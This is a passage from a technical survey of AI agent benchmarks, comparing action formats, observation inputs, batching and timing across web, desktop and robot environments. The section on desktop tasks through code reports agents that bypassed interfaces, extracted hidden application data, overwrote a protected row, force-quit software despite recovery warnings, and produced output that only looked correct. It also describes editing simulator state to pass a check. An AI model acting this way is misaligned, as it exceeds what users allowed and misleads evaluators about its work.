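Yao and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that clicks on raw pixels carry too little meaning to test whether agents understand language and make good decisions over a series of pages. "Buy" means the same thing in any shop, but the button's position varies from page to page, so learning to choose "Buy" carries over to other pages in a way that learning to click a certain pixel doesn't. High-level actions also make learning easier. WebShop gives a reward only at the purchase, and an agent using raw clicks would have to work out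 from that one number both what to buy and where the buttons are.

This argument was strong in 2022, when the agents were small models trained on about a thousand human shopping sessions. It is weaker for the general models of 2026, which can already use a mouse before they are tested. These models have had less exposure to robot arm control, and the same disagreement is still unresolved there.

### From household skills to arm movements

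Yang and colleagues define the levels of action in terms of what a robot can carry out. A low-level action is a single command that the robot can execute directly, such as "move forward 0.1 m" or a turn by a certain angle. A high-level action is a sequence of low-level ones:

aʰ = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ]

"Find a hand towel" is a high-level action because the robot has to turn, look for the towel and move towards it, perhaps several times. The number of steps depends on where the robot starts and where the towel is, but the whole search always counts as one action for the agent.

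Two of EmbodiedBench's four environments use high-level skills. EB-ALFRED, which runs on AI2-THOR, has eight: find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice. Combining these with the objects in the room gives 171 to 298 possible actions. A second cabinet has its own action, "find a cabinet_2". "Put down" needs only one action, since the agent can hold only one thing at a time.

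The "find" skill simplifies the task more than the other skills do. It takes the agent to any object the agent names, which removes much of the searching that a camera-only agent would have to do. EB-Habitat, the other high-level environment, has 70 skills and restricts navigation more. Its agent can travel only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it may have to visit several before it finds a target such as a toy airplane.

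The original ALFRED mixes low-level and high-level actions. Its agent walks one step at a time but slices a potato in a single action, after marking the potato in the camera image. As in OSWorld, the agent has to point to the right part of an image.

In EB-Navigation, the agent can move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, and tilt the camera up or down, each by a small fixed amount. It chooses one of these eight actions by its number in a list. There is no "find" action, so the agent has to navigate to a target such as a laptop by itself, and it has 20 steps to get there.

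In EB-Manipulation the agent controls a robot arm with seven numbers, for example `[57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]`. The first three give the position of the robot's hand, the next three give its rotation, and the last opens or closes the gripper. Yang and colleagues divided each position axis into 100 bins and each rotation axis into 120, so that a language model could write whole numbers instead of long decimals. They also gave the agent the position of every visible object in the same units, so part of moving the hand to a block is finding the block's coordinates and adjusting them.

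This command isn't entirely low-level by the definition above, because it specifies the hand's final pose and the simulator's planning software works out the path. A mouse click is similar, since the pyautogui library moves the pointer, presses the button and releases it. The difference between high-level and low-level actions is therefore one of degree, and a list of the decisions that the software makes for the agent is more informative than the label.

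High-level skills also depend on how well they are programmed. In the software that EB-ALFRED was built on, "put down" sometimes left an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so an agent could choose the right action and still fail. EmbodiedBench corrected errors like this.

### Continuous control, poses and programs

Researchers usually train a model to control a real robot. A vision-language-action model learns from robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into movements, expressed as numbers for the joints or the hand. RT-2, an early example from 2023, applies knowledge from web images and text to robot control. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and picks one, much as the agent does in EB-Manipulation. A later model, π₀, joins an image-and-text model to a separate component that generates continuous movements, so each number can take any value within its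 range.

Trained controllers run faster than general-purpose language models. Robot builders have therefore often combined the two, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. The language model decides what to do next, and the controller carries it out. In the humanoid system Helix, for instance, the controller runs 200 times a second.

Zhang and colleagues removed the trained controller to test whether a general model could choose the movements itself. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn the model receives three camera images and the current position of the arms, then calls a tool named `move_eef` ("eef" stands for end-effector, the robot's hand). The tool accepts up to 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for position in metres, three for rotation in degrees and one for the gripper. Any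 value the model leaves out stays unchanged. Ordinary software rejects targets that are out of reach, plans a path for the joints and executes it at 25 commands a second. The researchers left out commands such as "pick" and "place" because these would have solved part of the task outside the model. With this tool, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of its attempts and the older GPT-5.5 completed only 0.88%, so a workable action format does not guarantee that a model can use it.

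A general model can also write a program for the robot. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to do this. The program may call existing functions for vision and grasping, with loops and checks that run without the model. In VoxPoser, the model instead specifies which areas around the robot its hand should approach or avoid, and a planner computes the motion and updates it as new images come in. A program can react quickly, but it will still act on any wrong assumption written into it.

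Speed is a major reason to have a model write a controller instead of choosing each movement itself. When Zhang and colleagues wanted GPT-6 Astra to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, they had it write a controller that sends 45 joint values every 0.05 seconds. A language model that reasons before each movement couldn't send them that fast.

Other systems use both kinds of model, and the result depends on how they divide the work. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests two ways of doing this on RoboDojo with π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model. On its own, π₀.₅ succeeded 6.91% of the time. When Astra named a subgoal and left the movements to π₀.₅, the rate was no better, at 5.83%. When Astra reviewed π₀.₅'s proposed movements four at a time and could accept, change or reject them, the rate rose to 25.83%. A high-level command achieves little if the controller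 that carries it out is unreliable. This problem rarely comes up in household simulators with built-in skills, where "pick up the apple" generally works if the agent is in the right place.

Ready-made skills can also hold back an agent that doesn't need them. Dong and colleagues report an EmbodiedSkillBench comparison on 100 altered versions of tabletop tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 11% of them when it controlled the robot directly and 63% when it could use only stored skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 92% with direct control, 61% with skills alone, and 85% when it called skills selectively. The result supports both sides of the disagreement between WebShop's designers and OSWorld's, because restricting agents to high-level actions helped the weaker agent but lowered the stronger one's score.

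Some actions mainly change what the agent can see. On a computer, these include scrolling and switching tabs. A robot can do something similar by moving a camera on its hand. In a test with real robots in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the hand holding the stem couldn't see the opening. On a robot with one arm, the flower ended up beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and then succeeded. This use of the second arm wouldn't be obvious from a list of the robot's commands.

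### The size of a choice in bits

One way to compare action formats is to count the possible choices. If an agent has N actions to choose from and k of them would work, a random guess is right with probability k ÷ N. The size of the choice in bits is

bits = log₂(N ÷ k)

Guessing a coin toss correctly takes one bit of information, and each additional bit halves the chance that a random guess is right. In the table, k is 1 except for the button and the icon, where any pixel inside the shape is correct.

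| Choice | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 200 numbered elements on a web page | log₂ 200 | 7.6 |
| One exact pixel on a 1920 × 1080 screen | log₂ 2,073,600 | 21.0 |
| Any pixel on a button of 100 × 30 pixels | log₂ (2,073,600 ÷ 3,000) | 9.4 |
| Any pixel on an icon of 16 × 16 pixels | log₂ (2,073,600 ÷ 256) | 13.0 |
| One skill in EB-Habitat | log₂ 70 | 6.1 |
| One skill in EB-ALFRED | log₂ 171 to log₂ 298 | 7.4 to 8.2 |
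| One movement in EB-Navigation | log₂ 8 | 3.0 |
| One arm command in EB-Manipulation | 3 × log₂ 100 + 3 × log₂ 120 + log₂ 2 | 41.7 |

Although EB-ALFRED's kitchen is three-dimensional, an agent choosing a household skill there has about as many options as one choosing from a numbered web page in WebArena's shop.

Counting two million pixels as separate choices also exaggerates the difference between using a screenshot and using a list. Clicking on the button takes 9.4 bits, less than two bits more than choosing it from 200 numbered elements. But the agents of 2024 had much more trouble with screenshots than that gap suggests, because a count of choices leaves out grounding, the work of locating the button in the image.

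The arm command is the largest entry in the table, and it would remain large even with some room for error. Suppose a grasp works anywhere within three neighbouring bins on each position axis and ten on each rotation axis. The command then requires 3 × log₂ (100 ÷ 3) + 3 × log₂ (120 ÷ 10) + 1, or about 26.9 bits, still nearly three times as many as for the button. Continuous control has no fixed total, because the number of possible commands depends on the precision the task requires. Going from steps of 1 cm to steps of 1 mm adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each position axis.

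An action that takes more bits to specify isn't always harder to choose. The instructions in WebShop use 9,036 different words, so typing a five-word query from that vocabulary takes 5 × log₂ 9,036, or 65.7 bits, more than the arm command. But a language model can easily write a reasonable query because most of the words it needs are in the request.

Two action formats that use the same number of values can also give different results. For RoboDojo's robot, a hand pose and an arm's joint angles each take six numbers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that in an experiment that changed only the format, Astra succeeded 15.56% of the time with hand poses and 9.72% with joint angles. To use joint angles, the model has to work out how six rotations together move the hand, a calculation that ordinary software does when the model gives a pose. Commands that state a direction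 and a distance did slightly better than poses, at 18.06%, though the 2.5-point difference could be chance.

Letting the agent check a command before carrying it out can matter even more. In Dong and colleagues' VIA system, the model places a virtual gripper in the scene, then inspects and adjusts it before the robot moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on six simulated tasks from 25.0% to 73.3%.

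A task's difficulty also depends on how many choices the agent must make in a row. Each movement in EB-Navigation is only 3 bits, but a route may take up to 20 movements, or 60 bits in all. If an agent picked the right movement 95% of the time and could never correct a mistake, it would get all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task in OSWorld 2.0 when it acted one step at a time. Even with 99% accuracy, the probability of getting that many actions right in a row would be 4%. A long series of easy choices can therefore be harder than a single difficult one, although these figures are too pessimistic because real agents can often undo a wrong turn or click.

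Difficulty therefore depends on grounding, the length of the action sequence, and whether the action format suits what the model learned in training, as well as on the size of the action list.

### Desktop tasks through code

OSWorld's desktop includes a terminal, a window in which the user types commands to the operating system. An agent that opens it can write and run programs, so although the action space is formally still mouse and keyboard, in practice the agent can do anything a program can. It may then hardly need the graphical interface. For example, to change a column of 500 numbers in a spreadsheet, it can write a short script that edits the file instead of clicking on cells.

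Models differ widely in how much they use code, file operations and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) instead of the graphical interface. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its action budget on these methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on them and another 37% on the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks (19%, against 31% for Opus 4.7), but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks in the main comparison. The analysis of working styles used only one run per model, and the models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show which style is better.

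Using code works well when the result is a file with a clear structure, but it is riskier when the result has to exist in a program's own format or when a rule appears only on the screen. In one task, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7, which worked more through the visible program, kept the workbook's structure intact but missed an approval in another application. In a video task, GPT-5.5 produced something that looked like the requested video but didn't build the editable timeline the task required.

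Whether editing files with a script counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is for. If the user wants a correct spreadsheet, the method may not matter, and people who can write scripts also use them when they only need the result. A state check treats scripts and work in graphical programs alike because it checks only the result. But OSWorld 2.0 was designed to test work in graphical programs, and a model that edits files directly gives little evidence of that ability. Its analysis of which difficulties stopped the agents counted a difficulty as untested if the agent had taken a shortcut past it.

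Some shortcuts also go beyond what a user would expect. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from inside applications in about 14%. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. Removing the terminal would prevent part of this, but the terminal is a normal part of a computer, so the objection to browser-only actions would apply again.

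On a computer, an agent can change a document by editing its file directly, but embodied benchmarks have no real equivalent. A program that an agent writes for a robot still has to move the robot's hand to a potato, and the potato may slip. Only an agent with access to the simulator's internal state could skip the physical work, by changing the potato's recorded position to a spot on the counter. A state check might then pass, although no robot could do the same in a real kitchen.

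### Several actions at a time

An agent can also save time by batching, which means sending several actions before it looks again. For example, it can click on a field, type a name, press Tab and type an address, all from one screenshot. The table compares single and batched actions for two desktop agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* and for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, as reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. The last column gives averages per task for the desktop agents and the report's token count for each RoboDojo setting.

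| Test | Actions per turn | Success | Turns or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 190.5 turns |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 103 turns (481.8 actions) |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 318.4 turns |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 160.7 turns (597.1 actions) |
| RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra | One | 15.56% | 2.56 million tokens |
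| RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra | Always four | 11.39% | 0.44 million tokens |
| RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra | One to four, as the model chooses | 20.00% | 1.15 million tokens |

With batching, both Claude models needed about half as many turns but carried out roughly twice as many individual actions or more. They also completed more tasks, but the benchmark has only 108, and the gains were about two tasks for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7. The price per task fell only slightly.

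Later actions in a batch are risky because they rely on an old picture. Filling in a form is fairly safe because the fields stay where they are, but if the first click opens an unexpected window, everything the agent types afterwards may go to the wrong place. The risk is greater for a robot arm, since a hand that lands a centimetre off may push the object away before the next movement. This may be why a fixed batch of four lowered Astra's success on RoboDojo. The model did better when it could choose a batch size from one to four, which let it plan several movements through empty space and then look again before a grasp.

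EmbodiedBench also lets the model decide how many actions to plan at once, and the model replans from the latest state whenever an action fails. Yang and colleagues chose this partly because a single small movement barely changes the camera image, so checking a new image after every step would be inefficient. Such a batch fits their definition of a high-level action, except that the agent assembles the sequence itself instead of choosing it from a list.

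Batching also makes step limits harder to compare. OSWorld 2.0's 500-step limit counts turns, each of which can include several actions. Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 actions per turn with batching, while GPT-5.5, which always batches, averaged 1.6.

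## Experiments that change what the agent is given

Desktop and household benchmarks differ in their tasks, software and scoring, so comparing their scores can't show how much the interface mattered. A better experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes only what the agent receives. An experiment that removes an input, such as the images, is called an ablation. Several groups have run experiments like these on computers and in simulated rooms, although changing the interface often changes other things too.

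### OSWorld with text, screenshots and marks

In 2024 Xie and colleagues tested models on OSWorld's 369 tasks with the accessibility tree, with a screenshot, with both, and with a marked screenshot. The models are now obsolete. The best completed about one task in eight, while people completed 72.36%. GPT-4 and the first Gemini Pro worked from text, so the last three columns show results for their image-reading versions instead.

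| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / GPT-4V | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini Pro / Gemini Pro Vision | 2.37% | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

GPT-4o gives a cleaner comparison than GPT-4 because it was tested with all four formats. With both the tree and the screenshot, it scored more than twice as high as with the screenshot alone, but practically the same as with the tree alone. A model that can't find a button in the screenshot can copy its position from the tree.

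Marks are another way around the same difficulty. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got their best results with them. GPT-4V did far better with marks than with a plain screenshot, and about as well as with the screenshot and the tree, since the difference of 0.4 points is only one or two tasks. But GPT-4o's score fell by more than half when marks replaced the tree's coordinates.

The figures only partly support Xie and colleagues' suspicion that crowded spreadsheets cancelled out the benefit of the boxes. GPT-4V scored higher on office tasks with marks (8.55%) than with the screenshot and tree (6.99%), and GPT-4o scored lower with marks in every task category, including those with no spreadsheets. Models probably also differed in how well they could match a number in the text to a small box in the picture.

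### Newer comparisons on computers

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison on 275 data-science tasks, such as calculating a new column from two data files and charting the result. The agents worked on an Ubuntu desktop that runs on OSWorld's software, once with screenshots alone and once with screenshots and the accessibility tree. Eight of the nine proprietary models did better with the tree. Claude 4.6 Sonnet rose from 50.55% to 56.70% and GPT-5 from 23.63% to 29.81%. OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 8.13% to 6.61%, perhaps because it was trained to work from screenshots.

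Adding the accessibility tree raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score by about an eighth, whereas it had roughly doubled GPT-4o's score in OSWorld. Better vision is one likely reason for the smaller gain, but the tasks matter too. GPT-4o's score rose by only about a quarter on the data-science tasks, from 19.34% to 24.54%. Much of that work is writing code in an editor, where the agent has fewer small buttons to find.

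Some newer models don't benefit from the tree. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding it on 100 graphical tasks in professional engineering software. It helped Kimi K3, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was 29.1 with the tree and 29.8 without it.

Results also depend on the software. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business programs, reports the best results with screenshot and tree together and the worst with screenshots alone. The tree alone was inadequate for older company software, whose labels were often incomplete. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that a plain list of elements doesn't distinguish the buttons in an open dialog box from those in the window behind it, so an agent may keep trying to press a button that the dialog has blocked. An agent with a screenshot can see the dialog but often clicks slightly off target.

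Text structure still helped many models in 2026, but no longer reliably. Benchmark designers may prefer screenshots even where the tree would raise scores. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers several platforms, supports both formats but reports results with screenshots because they are available everywhere.

### Web tasks that need pictures or sound

OSWorld mixes tasks that depend on appearance with tasks that can be done from text alone. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 web tasks designed to require vision. In one, the agent has to buy the cheapest red blanket in a shop category. In another, it receives a photograph of a man and has to add something like his shirt to a wish list. About a quarter of the tasks include a picture in the request. The tasks run on a shop, a forum and a classified advertisements site. College students completed 88.70% of a sample of 230 tasks.

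| Model | What it received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 | Tree with image captions | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V | Tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V | Marked screenshot, its text list and captions | 16.37% |

The captions came from BLIP-2, a smaller image model that described every picture on the page in a few words. They raised the score by 5.5 points, or about 50 tasks, while the screenshot added 2.3 points, or about 21 tasks. Over half of the benefit of vision therefore reached the agent as text. BLIP-2 wrote the captions without knowing the task, so a caption could mention a shirt but leave out the colour the agent needed.

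Without any visual information, GPT-4 still completed 7.25% of the tasks, although the designers meant every task to require it. Some product titles probably mention the colour, which could let a model complete a task without seeing the image. Another 46 tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by stopping and giving the right reason.

Marks raised GPT-4V's score on the forum (12.38% to 17.14%) and the classifieds site (8.12% to 9.83%) but lowered it slightly in the shop (19.74% to 19.31%). Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to pages with many small pictures close together, which the tree doesn't separate well. The agent named elements by number both with and without marks, so adding marks didn't also change how it clicked, as it did in OSWorld.

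*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) extended the idea to sound and video. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, and 79 of them involve recordings. The agent can request a transcript of a recording or a set of still frames. One task asks whether a video about electronic components shows any soldering. The transcript has no mention of it, but two frames, at about 129 and 145 seconds, show a soldering iron. An agent that requested both the transcript and frames answered correctly.

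The researchers then took these media tools away. Afterwards, they went through the 79 tasks and picked out 43 that an agent can't solve from titles, thumbnails and other page information.

| Model | All 79 tasks, no tools | All 79, with tools | The 43 tasks, no tools | The 43, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.5% | 38.0% | 2.3% | 30.2% |
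| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 57.0% | 14.0% | 48.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed more than a quarter of the "audio and video" tasks without access to any audio or video. On the narrower set, the tools increased the number of video tasks it completed from 5 to 18 of 23, but the number of audio tasks only from 1 to 3 of 20.

### Prompts and harnesses

Changing the prompt can affect scores as much as switching between text and images. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests administrative work in healthcare, varied both the observation and the prompt. Agents generally did better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone, and better when the prompt explained how the web portals worked. The tree was especially useful when combined with that explanation, which a comparison of observation formats under a single prompt would not have shown.

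Before their main experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the agent example pairs of observations and actions, a method from VisualWebArena, and its success rate with screenshots was 2.79%. In the main experiment, they gave the agent its own three most recent steps instead, and GPT-4V reached 5.26%.

The harness can matter more than either. Kerboua and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent, a fairly simple research harness, and in OpenCode, a coding assistant with added browser-control tools. On the 221 tasks without audio or video, the model completed 26.2% in GenericAgent and 47.5% in OpenCode. That 21-point gap is larger than any difference between observation formats in OSWorld. The harnesses extract pages and carry out actions differently, so the cause could be the observation, the tools or how the harness organises the work. Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting such gaps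 to the model or the harness alone.

Sometimes the tasks change along with the interface. In EngiWorld, all seven models did worse in graphical programs than at the command line. But the 610 graphical tasks are different from the 691 command-line tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone.

### EmbodiedBench with and without images

In February 2025, Yang and colleagues tested whether household agents need their cameras. They ran 19 models on EmbodiedBench's 1,128 tasks, with 300 each in EB-ALFRED, EB-Habitat and EB-Navigation and 228 in EB-Manipulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the two environments with high-level skills (64.0% in EB-ALFRED and 68.0% in EB-Habitat), and GPT-4o scored highest in the two with low-level actions (57.7% in EB-Navigation and 28.9% in EB-Manipulation). The best open-weight scores were lower in all four environments, at 40.0% in EB-ALFRED,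 52.3% in EB-Habitat, 48.7% in EB-Navigation and 21.9% in EB-Manipulation.

The tasks in each environment fall into five or six groups, each testing one ability, such as common sense or recognising an object by its colour or shape. Long tasks were usually the hardest. In EB-Habitat, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the basic tasks but 58% of the long ones.

Yang and colleagues then ran GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, without images.

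| Environment | Actions | GPT-4o, with images | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o-mini, with images | GPT-4o-mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | High-level skills | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | High-level skills | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | Low-level actions | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | Low-level actions | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

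The standard error measures how much a score is likely to vary by chance. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At 57% on 300 tasks, that is √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 300), or about 2.9 percentage points, so GPT-4o's changes of 1.7 and 3.0 points in the first two environments are too small to mean much. Its drop of 40.3 points in navigation, about 121 tasks, is far larger than chance would likely explain. On long navigation tasks, its success rate fell from 55.0% to zero.

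In EB-ALFRED, an agent can manage a kitchen without images because the text already contains most of what it needs. The prompt lists every skill the agent can use and the objects each one applies to, so it also serves as an inventory of the room, and the "find" skill searches for objects. After each action, the simulator returns text stating whether the action worked and, if not, a possible reason. Even on tasks that describe objects by appearance, GPT-4o scored 46% with images and 52% without them. In these tasks, the agent can use the list to guess which object is meant, such as an apple when the task mentions a round red fruit.

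Another possible explanation is that the images contained useful information and GPT-4o used it poorly. Yang and colleagues take this possibility seriously and call for better ways to use images in high-level tasks. But their analysis of 110 failed attempts supports the first explanation more, at least for EB-ALFRED. Perception errors accounted for only 4% of GPT-4o's failures there, compared with 33% in EB-Manipulation. Most EB-ALFRED failures came from plans with faults such as missing steps or actions that weren't possible at that point.

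EB-Habitat's long tasks are an exception to the averages. GPT-4o's success rate on them fell from 64% with images to 36% without, a loss of 14 tasks out of 50. Agents there have to search for objects themselves, so an image that shows what is on a table can save them a lot of time. The two high-level environments therefore differ in how much vision they require.

A benchmark can therefore test vision on a website or fail to test it in a 3D scene, depending on whether the agent could get the facts in the images some other way. Claude Opus 5.5's score on WebArena-Pro's video tasks depended heavily on access to the frames, whereas GPT-4o's average in a simulated kitchen hardly depended on the camera.

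### Changing one part of the embodied interface

Yang and colleagues also removed smaller parts of the interface. In EB-ALFRED, removing the text feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. The prompt normally contains ten worked examples, and without any, success fell to about 40%. Both kinds of text mattered more than the images in this environment.

The experiments on images used EB-Manipulation, where the camera image normally has numbered detection boxes around the objects, much like the marks on a screenshot. Without the boxes, GPT-4o fell from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.5% to 29.2%. With no image at all, GPT-4o scored 16.7% on the same tasks. The boxes thus account for more than half of what GPT-4o gained from the image, probably because they show which object belongs to which set of coordinates in the text.

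These differences amount to a few tasks, since the basic group in EB-Manipulation has only 48. GPT-4o completed 19 of them with boxes, 13 without boxes and 8 without an image. The feedback experiment used 50 tasks, so a 10-point drop means five more failures. The direction of these results is believable, but another set of 50 tasks could easily give a drop half or twice as large.

Image resolution had no simple effect either. In EB-Manipulation, images of 500 × 500 pixels worked better than 300 × 300 or 700 × 700. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra detail in the largest images distracted the models. In EngiWorld's newer tests, by contrast, full-resolution screenshots worked best, probably because engineering programs have many small labels.

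The models made poor use of images from earlier steps but benefited from images in the worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed eight more tasks, a gain of 16.7 points, when the examples included pictures of successful movements as well as text. How well a model uses images may depend on the prompt, which is another reason for caution about the high-level results.

Researchers have since run newer models on EmbodiedBench, but these tests leave the question about images open. In *Capek 0.5*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on the two high-level environments with the default settings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, scored 50.7% in EB-ALFRED and 46.0% in EB-Habitat. Capek 0.5, which they made by training that model further on spatial reasoning, video, action guidance and checking results, scored 55.3% and 63.0%. They didn't repeat the test without images, so the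 gains could come from better vision, better planning or both.

The harness also affects embodied scores. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agent software with separate parts for interaction, planning, execution and memory, and tested it on several established embodied benchmarks, including EmbodiedBench. It raised overall scores by 0.7 to 9.0 points over the corresponding baselines. The largest gain is about as much as GPT-4o lost when Yang and colleagues removed its text feedback.

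### ALFWorld's text games and 3D rooms

Removing images from a 3D benchmark leaves only the text its designers happened to include. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) takes a more controlled approach, building the same household tasks as both a text game and a 3D scene. The 3D version comes from ALFRED. A formal planning language describes the objects in each room and their locations, and TextWorld, a text-game engine, turns that description into a corresponding text game.

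In the text game, the agent reads sentences such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1" and types commands such as `put mug 1 on desk 2`. Heating a potato takes one command in the game, but in the 3D scene the agent has to put the potato in the microwave and turn it on. ALFWorld covers six of ALFRED's seven task types and has 3,553 training tasks. It tests agents on 140 tasks in rooms from training and 134 in new rooms.

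The researchers' agent, BUTLER, has three parts. A language model learns to play the text game by imitating a rule-based expert. In the 3D scene, an object detector identifies objects in the camera image and inserts their names into sentence templates, so the language model reads the same kind of text as in the game. A controller then converts each command into steps, turns and grasps. The controller relies on a ready-made map of the furniture, which is privileged information.

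To separate the causes of failure, Shridhar and colleagues also tested a version that received the true list of objects and jumped straight to its destinations. The table gives the results for agents trained on all six task types together in the text game, with no further training in 3D.

| Test | Source of the text | Movement | Known rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text game | The game itself | One command | 40% | 35% |
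| 3D with perfect help | True list of objects | Jumps to the destination | 37% | 26% |
| 3D with BUTLER's own parts | Object detector | Walks, using a map | 19% | 10% |

In new rooms, scores fell 9 points when the agent moved from the game to the 3D scene, even with perfect perception and movement. Part of the reason is physical. In the game, the player can put a large pot in the microwave, but in the 3D scene the pot may not fit. Scores fell another 16 points when a real detector and real walking replaced the perfect versions. This larger drop reflects errors in both perception and movement.

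A second experiment kept the controller and commands the same but gave the agent numerical features from an image-recognition network instead of sentences. In new rooms, it completed 6.0% of the tasks with features from ResNet-18 and 4.5% with features from the same kind of detector that BUTLER uses, compared with 10.1% for BUTLER. An agent with no observations completed none. These results show that small networks in 2020 learned more easily from a list of objects than from image features. They are weak evidence about current models, which are pretrained on vast numbers of images, and the gap is only six to eight tasks out of 134.

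Training in the text game also seemed to prepare agents better for new rooms. After 50,000 practice episodes, agents trained only in the game completed 34.3% of the 3D tasks in new rooms, while agents trained only in 3D completed 23.1%. In known rooms the 3D-trained agents did better, completing 33.6% against 27.1%. Both groups had perfect help during the test, so neither had to recognise anything in a picture. The experiment therefore mainly compares practice in a simplified world with practice in one where physical obstacles can interrupt a sensible plan. The game was also about seven times faster, since it doesn't have to draw images or simulate physics.

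ALFWorld's text game can run without the 3D scene, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses it that way. Its prompt describes the model as a home robot with ten skills, and the model reads a list of the furniture before choosing where to go. The agent never receives an image, so its score is evidence about planning household tasks rather than visual perception.

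## Feedback, time and knowing when to stop

ALFWorld's text game waits until the agent chooses its next command. Most web, desktop and embodied benchmarks also wait, so a slow agent can still score well. They differ more in how easily an agent can reverse a mistake and whether it has to recognise that it has finished.

### Benchmarks that wait for the agent

In WebShop and WebArena, an agent that clicks "Add to Cart" gets the same page whether it took two seconds or two minutes to decide. This is partly because transitions are deterministic and partly because the sites are private copies with no other customers. Determinism alone doesn't guarantee it, since a deterministic page can still change with time, as a countdown clock does.

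Desktop benchmarks run real programs, which need a moment to respond to a click, so OSWorld's software waits two seconds after every action. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, this wait makes up most of the delay between an action and the next screenshot. Fetching the screenshot adds only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The tests in *OSWORLD 2.0* used a three-second pause. Agents can also choose to wait, and these waits made up 13.9% of all actions in the OSWorld 2.0 analysis.

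These pauses let pages finish loading, but *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) objects that they also hide timing failures. An agent that never checks whether a page has loaded will do fine if the page takes one second and the pause lasts three. The objection matters little for editing a spreadsheet but more for live dashboards, rotating banners and games, which appear in another benchmark, DynaCU-Bench.

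*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) divides each step into four events: the screen changes, the agent receives an observation, the model commits to a decision, and the program receives the action. An agent can miss a change, decide from an outdated screenshot, or make the right choice too late. A faster model would help with late actions but would still miss a message that appeared and vanished between two screenshots.

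Many 3D simulators also pause while the model thinks, even when they simulate physics in detail. *RoboDyna* (2026) describes this as typical of standard benchmarks for robot arms. Moving objects don't necessarily add time pressure. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives the example of MoveBench, where the robot has to grasp objects that speed up or move irregularly. The simulation ignores the time the model takes to respond, so the agent has to allow for an object's motion only while the arm is moving.

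### Simulators that keep moving

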